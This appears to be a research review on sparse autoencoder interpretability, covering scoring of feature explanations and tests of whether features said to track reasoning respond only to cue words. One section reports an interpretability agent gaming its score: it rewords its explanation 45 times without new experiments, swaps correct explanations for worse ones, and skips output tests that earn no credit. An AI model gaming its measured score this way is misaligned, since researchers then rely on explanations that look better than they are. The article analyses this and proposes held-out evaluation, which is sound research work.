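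The averages also suggest that the judge was a large part of the problem. The experts were about 27 points behind Delphi on detection and 20 on fuzzing, but less than two on the embedding score. If their explanations had named the wrong concepts, the embedding scores should have fallen too. However, the embedding score is a rough measure. Paulo and colleagues found that its correlation with human ratings was 0.32, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing.

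The human explanation of another feature was that it predicts a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. Correctly describing a feature's effect on the output earns little credit in detection. Another human explanation, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5%, although it had worked well in manual tests. That score is worse than guessing, so the explanation apparently led the judge to choose the wrong texts.

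Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores may have a ceiling because many SAE features have no simple explanation. Their data partly support this. For the five features whose activations were most concentrated on a single token, the best method averaged 91.6%, compared with 76.7% for the five whose activations were most spread out. But while a ceiling would keep good explanations from scoring higher than Delphi's, it wouldn't explain why the experts' explanations scored so much lower.

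A high score can also reflect a simple pattern in the text that has little to do with what the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that in many settings, these scores couldn't separate SAEs trained on real language models from SAEs trained on models with random weights.

Two further tests would help separate the possible reasons for the experts' low scores. The first is to score the same explanations again on both random texts and near misses, using several judges, including people. If a better judge raised the experts' scores on random texts, their low scores were partly due to the original judge misapplying their explanations. If the experts then outscored Delphi only on near misses, the original test had also failed to reward explanations for getting the exact boundaries of activation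 right.

For the second test, which doesn't need a judge, a researcher can run the model on texts for which the two explanations lead to different predictions, such as "The project has cost $2 million to date". If most of these texts activate the feature, the longer explanation is better on this point, whatever its detection score. If they don't, the experts were wrong to include the phrase.

### Rewording an explanation to raise its score

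An agent that can see its score may learn to improve the score instead of the explanation. In one run, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded its explanation 45 times in a row without running another experiment, for a gain of 2%. In several other runs, it found a correct explanation partway through and later replaced it with a worse one. It also rarely tested a feature's effect on the output, since this didn't raise its scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's.

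A simple program that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result did better than both Delphi and the agent. This shows how easily selection can raise the score. Suppose 45 wordings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is scored on a different set of 100 texts. Each score has a standard error of four percentage points, so the best of the 45 would score about 89% on average. Testing every wording on the same texts would make this effect smaller, but a gain of 2% could still easily be due to chance.

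The usual remedy is to keep some texts away from the agent and score only the final explanation on them, so that the agent can't fit its explanation to those texts. They should include near misses that the agent didn't write, because otherwise the final test could miss the same cases as the search. The agent can still learn what kind of wording a judge scores highly, so it is also worth using a different judge for the final score.

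### What the search costs

Running the agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Explaining all of the roughly 16,000 features in the SAE that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied would cost about $6,000 to $28,000, and explaining a million features would cost at least $390,000. Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing ordinary explanations for a million features costs only $200, and that detection scoring adds about $6,000.

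Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent made 13 calls to a language model and cost about 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini, 34 times as much as a single explanation. They estimated that the same search would cost about 12 cents with GPT-5.4. An agent makes most sense for the few features that a researcher plans to rely on, or for those where cheap tests with near misses have already found a problem.

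## A worked case: features said to track reasoning

A search for counterexamples can also test a claim that researchers have already published. Several studies had reported SAE features that track a language model's reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, put features of this kind through two tests, and none met their criteria. (Ma also led the separate 2025 study on revising explanations.)

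### How earlier studies chose their features

Researchers usually compare a feature's activations on chain-of-thought answers, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, with its activations on direct answers or ordinary text. They call it a reasoning feature if it activates much more on the chain-of-thought answers. *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein), for example, compares features of two small models that solved math problems with and without chain-of-thought prompts.

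Other studies start from particular words. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, chose ten words typical of hesitation and reconsideration in DeepSeek-R1's output. They ranked 65,536 features by how much of their activation fell within a few tokens of those words. After studying the top 200 by hand, they kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also finds candidate features through keywords, and lists the need to choose them by hand as a limitation.

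Neither approach can separate reasoning from the words that usually accompany it. Chain-of-thought answers contain more reasoning than ordinary text, but also more sentences that begin with "Let", "So" or "Wait". A feature that responds only to "wait" would pass both kinds of selection. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair of sentences that would expose such a feature. "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but no reasoning, while "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" revises a plan without using the word.

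Making the two collections more alike helps only if it removes every such difference. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, compared good reasoning with bad, so both collections contained reasoning. Some features separated the two well, but mostly because the good solutions were more often complete. For instance, 99% of the good solutions put the final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones.

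### The candidates and the criteria

Ma and colleagues selected their candidates by the usual method so that they could test what it finds. They used two collections of reasoning, one of difficult math problems and one of general questions, and took ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. From each source they sampled 1,000 passages, cut to 64 tokens. For every feature, they recorded the highest activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

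$$d=\frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}}-\bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two average activations, and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates. The main experiments covered seven layers across three models, each with both collections of reasoning, for 14 configurations. Another eight configurations used other models or other ways of ranking the features.

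To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a candidate had to meet three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it activates reliably on reasoning in many domains, and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it does not activate on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- **Semantic invariance:** it stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in another style without changing the logic.

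Two results already suggested that few candidates would meet even the first of these. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues also ranked the features by AUROC for telling reasoning passages from ordinary ones, and the top 100 averaged only 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. The candidates also depended heavily on the collection used to choose them. A feature for reasoning in general should be chosen with either collection, but for the same layer of the same Gemma 3 model, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates chosen with math problems were also among the 100 chosen with general questions.

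However, a feature could genuinely track one kind of reasoning and still have a low AUROC. For example, a feature for backtracking (revising an earlier step) should not activate on the many reasoning passages that contain no backtracking. The definition mentions deduction, counterfactual reasoning and planning, but a feature that detects only one of them would not meet it.

### Why sparsity can favor the cue

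The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. It describes the model's activation vector on a reasoning text as the sum of a stable part and a varied part:

$$\mathbf{h}=a\,\mathbf{v}_1+b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ represents a cue that all reasoning texts share, such as a typical word, and $a$ is the cue's strength. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, with an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. All $k$ directions are at right angles to each other, and the SAE already has a feature for each.

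The SAE then chooses feature activations $z_i$ that reconstruct $\mathbf{h}$ while keeping their total size small, with a constant $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. If $x_i$ is the strength of $\mathbf{h}$ in direction $i$, the best choice is

$$z_i=\mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i|-\frac{\lambda}{2},\;0\right)$$

The penalty therefore takes $\lambda/2$ off every direction and removes any direction weaker than that. A cue concentrated in one direction loses $\lambda/2$ once. The varied part loses it in every direction, and if there are many directions, most of them are too weak to survive. The expected share of the varied part's squared length that remains is

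$$2\Big[(1+u^2)\big(1-\Phi(u)\big)-u\,\phi(u)\Big],\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. This table gives the result for $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, so that the cue and the varied part start out equally strong.

| Directions in the varied part | Share of the varied part kept | Share of the cue kept |
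|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 56% |
| 4 | 42% | 56% |
| 25 | 8% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 56% |

The paper proves a similar limit for Top-K SAEs. If the SAE keeps 20 active features and the varied part covers 2,000 directions, it recovers less than 19% of that part on average. The mechanism differs from feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one.

This analysis explains how an SAE could keep "wait" and lose most of the reasoning around it, but it doesn't show that real SAEs do. Ma and colleagues call it "stylized" and say it doesn't fully describe how SAEs train. The result also applies to any stable direction, whether or not it represents a word. If all reasoning texts shared a direction for reasoning itself, the SAE would keep that direction too, so only experiments can show what the stable part is.

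### Adding a few words to ordinary text

The token injection test checks whether cue words alone are enough to activate a candidate. Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which each candidate activated most strongly in reasoning texts. They added a few of these to 500 ordinary passages and compared the activations with those on 500 unedited passages. They tried eight ways of adding them, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or inserting one phrase of three tokens. They then categorized each candidate using the result from the method with the largest effect.

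| Category | Effect size ($d$) | Average share of candidates | Range over the 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

Across all 22 configurations, between 43% and 96% of the candidates responded at least weakly. The abstract gives the range as 45% to 90%, but that fits only the 14 main configurations. The first version of the preprint gave 59% to 94% for 20 configurations. Large effects were much less common in the two older Gemma 2 models, where at most 8% of candidates showed them.

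A weak effect is only slight evidence against the claim that a feature tracks reasoning. If activations follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.2 means that an edited passage activates the feature more than an unedited one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect. Words such as "let" and "so" are also evidence that a text contains reasoning, so a feature that tracks the likelihood of reasoning should respond to them a little. With an effect size of 0.8, the edited passage activates the feature more 71% of the time, which is harder to reconcile with a feature that tracks reasoning.

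The added words came closer to the effect of real reasoning when measured by the mean than by the median. For one layer of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, the mean activation over all candidates was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the edits and 558 on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues conclude that the edits brought activations to the same level as reasoning, but a few features with very large activations dominate these means. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a typical candidate the added words seem to have closed only about a third of the gap. This layer also had the most context-dependent candidates, so the gap may be smaller in other configurations.

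The comparison also lacks a control edit, such as adding three unrelated words of similar frequency, so part of the effect could come from the oddness of the edited passages.

### Searching for counterexamples on both sides

Candidates that didn't respond to added words went on to a harder test, with at most 20 per configuration. The language model Gemini 3 Pro received a candidate's strongest tokens and some activating texts, and ran a search in rounds:

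1. It proposed a pattern that the feature might detect.
2. It wrote five texts that fit the pattern but contained no reasoning.
3. It paraphrased activating texts in five ways that kept the reasoning but avoided the pattern.
4. The researchers' software ran all ten texts through the model and returned the activations.

A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm only if the feature's activation on it exceeded 50% of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as silent only if the feature's activation on it stayed below 5% of that maximum. Activations between these thresholds counted as neither. The search stopped when it had three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds.

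In the first version of the study, Gemini wrote new reasoning texts instead of paraphrases. Paraphrasing is a better test because each text that doesn't activate the feature can then be compared with one known to activate it.

Gemini classified all 248 features tested in the main experiments as responding to something other than reasoning, 236 of them with high confidence. None of the 117 features tested from three other models qualified as a reasoning feature either.

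Feature 1123 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, for example, activated on a text about Jane, who has seven stickers and gives four away. The writer concludes that "the operation I need to perform is subtraction". The feature did not activate on a paraphrase that began "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic" and did the same subtraction. But it activated strongly on a text about maintenance that included "I first comprehensively filtered the water supply". Gemini's interpretation was that the feature responds to first-person accounts that combine words like "first" and "next" with adverbs like "effectively" and "thoroughly".

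The sticker texts aren't a minimal pair, because the paraphrase removes the first person, the sequence words and the description of choosing an operation. Any of these changes could explain why the feature doesn't activate on the paraphrase. The paraphrase also leaves out deliberation, but the water supply text is evidence against the feature tracking that, since its writer describes finished work without deliberating.

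Whether an activation of feature 14872 is a false alarm can depend on what counts as reasoning. In one supposed false alarm, a text about assembling a bookshelf, the writer says "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece" and then looks for pre-drilled holes to find out. Gemini wrote it as an example of text without reasoning, but the study's definition includes planning, and working out which board goes where seems to qualify. This false alarm is therefore doubtful, but the feature still fails because it activated on a text about sharing 17 candies between two children and not on a paraphrase with the same division.

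In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give a useful rule: a control has to preserve whatever the claim requires to stay the same. Testing a claim that a feature tracks reasoning in any style requires paraphrases that keep every step of the reasoning. A feature described as "first-person planning" wouldn't have to stay active when the text changes to the third person.

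### Finding exceptions and measuring how common they are

Three counterexamples of each kind show that a feature has exceptions, but not how often they occur. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind for one feature. This table shows how often the search would find three of each kind if each text had the same chance of producing a counterexample, independently of the others.

| Chance that one text succeeds | Chance of finding three of each kind |
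|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 99.7% |

A feature that behaved correctly on 90% of the texts written to break it would therefore still fail the test about four times out of five. It could do much better than 90% on ordinary text.

The speed of the searches suggests that most of the features were worse than that. Ma and colleagues report how many rounds the search took for 153 features, and 75% of those searches finished within two. If only 10% of the texts had succeeded, fewer than 1% of searches would have finished so soon. A success rate of roughly 40% would fit the figures better. But Gemini designed these texts as counterexamples, so the rate doesn't show how often the features would misclassify typical reasoning.

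Estimating that requires passages chosen independently of the activations, and Wang and colleagues did something close to this. They had a language model write 500 passages for each of five types of reasoning, including backtracking, and used 400 of them to choose the feature that best detected each type. For each of the other 100, the language model wrote one passage with the same type of reasoning but no cue words, and one with cue words but no reasoning. They counted a feature as active when its activation was above a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded.

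Without the cue words, the backtracking features of two ordinary SAEs, which encode one token at a time, detected fewer than 5% of the passages. This agrees with Ma and colleagues. But a feature from a new type of SAE, which encodes the average activation over a stretch of text, detected 66% (margin of error about nine percentage points). So at least one feature can detect a type of reasoning fairly often without the usual words.

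The comparison favored the new SAEs because the rewriting targeted words that had activated the ordinary SAEs' features. The overall results were also weaker than the backtracking figure. Wang and colleagues scored each feature by averaging the share of cue-free passages it detected and the share of cue-only passages it correctly ignored. A feature that never activated would score 50%. Across the five types of reasoning, the ordinary SAEs scored 47% and 26%, and three versions of one new design scored between 59% and 64%.

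### The verdict and the missing control

Gemini proposed the patterns, wrote the texts, interpreted the results and gave the final verdict. The activations were measured, but deciding whether a text contains reasoning takes judgment, and Ma and colleagues don't report having people check those decisions. Independent readers could judge the texts without seeing the activations. The verdict also didn't follow automatically from the number of counterexamples. Three searches ran for all ten rounds, and Gemini still had to classify those features using whatever it had found.

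A more serious gap is that Ma and colleagues don't report testing their procedure on features already known to be sound. If every feature fails a test, the features may all be bad, or the test may be impossible to pass. The 2023 feature for Arabic script could serve as a control, with paraphrases that stay in Arabic. But script is much easier to recognize than reasoning, so a pass would show only that the procedure can approve a simple feature.

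A closer control would be a classifier trained to recognize reasoning in many styles and checked on a separate set of labeled texts. If Gemini found three counterexamples of each kind for that classifier too, researchers could learn little about SAE features from their failing the test. If the classifier passed, the result of zero out of 248 would be much stronger.

### Limits and the earlier claims

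Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by comparing reasoning with ordinary text. They don't rule out features that respond to both cue words and reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) provides some evidence on the last possibility. It trained classifiers on all of an ordinary SAE's feature activations to predict properties of each reasoning step. For most properties, the classifiers did no better than simple statistical baselines, even when they combined all the tokens in a step. This suggests that looking at many features together doesn't always recover the missing information, although the comparison was part of the paper's argument for a different kind of SAE.

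The results don't directly refute Galichin and colleagues either. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but chose their own 100 candidates for each collection, and they don't report testing the 46 features from the earlier study.

Galichin and colleagues also tested features by steering, which means raising a feature's activation while the model writes. Steering each of seven selected features raised accuracy on 30 competition math problems from 53.3% to between 56.7% and 66.7%, or one to four more problems solved. Ma and colleagues reply that such gains don't show that a feature represents reasoning. Steering a feature for "wait" could make the model write the word more often and then check its work, using abilities that lie elsewhere in the model.

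The steering experiment in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* adds little. Raising three features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct reduced accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The paper's final abstract calls the changes minimal, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so steering that strong had probably disrupted the model's answers in general.

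As far as is known, the earlier researchers have not replied. The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to run both tests on the 46 features and on a control that ought to pass.
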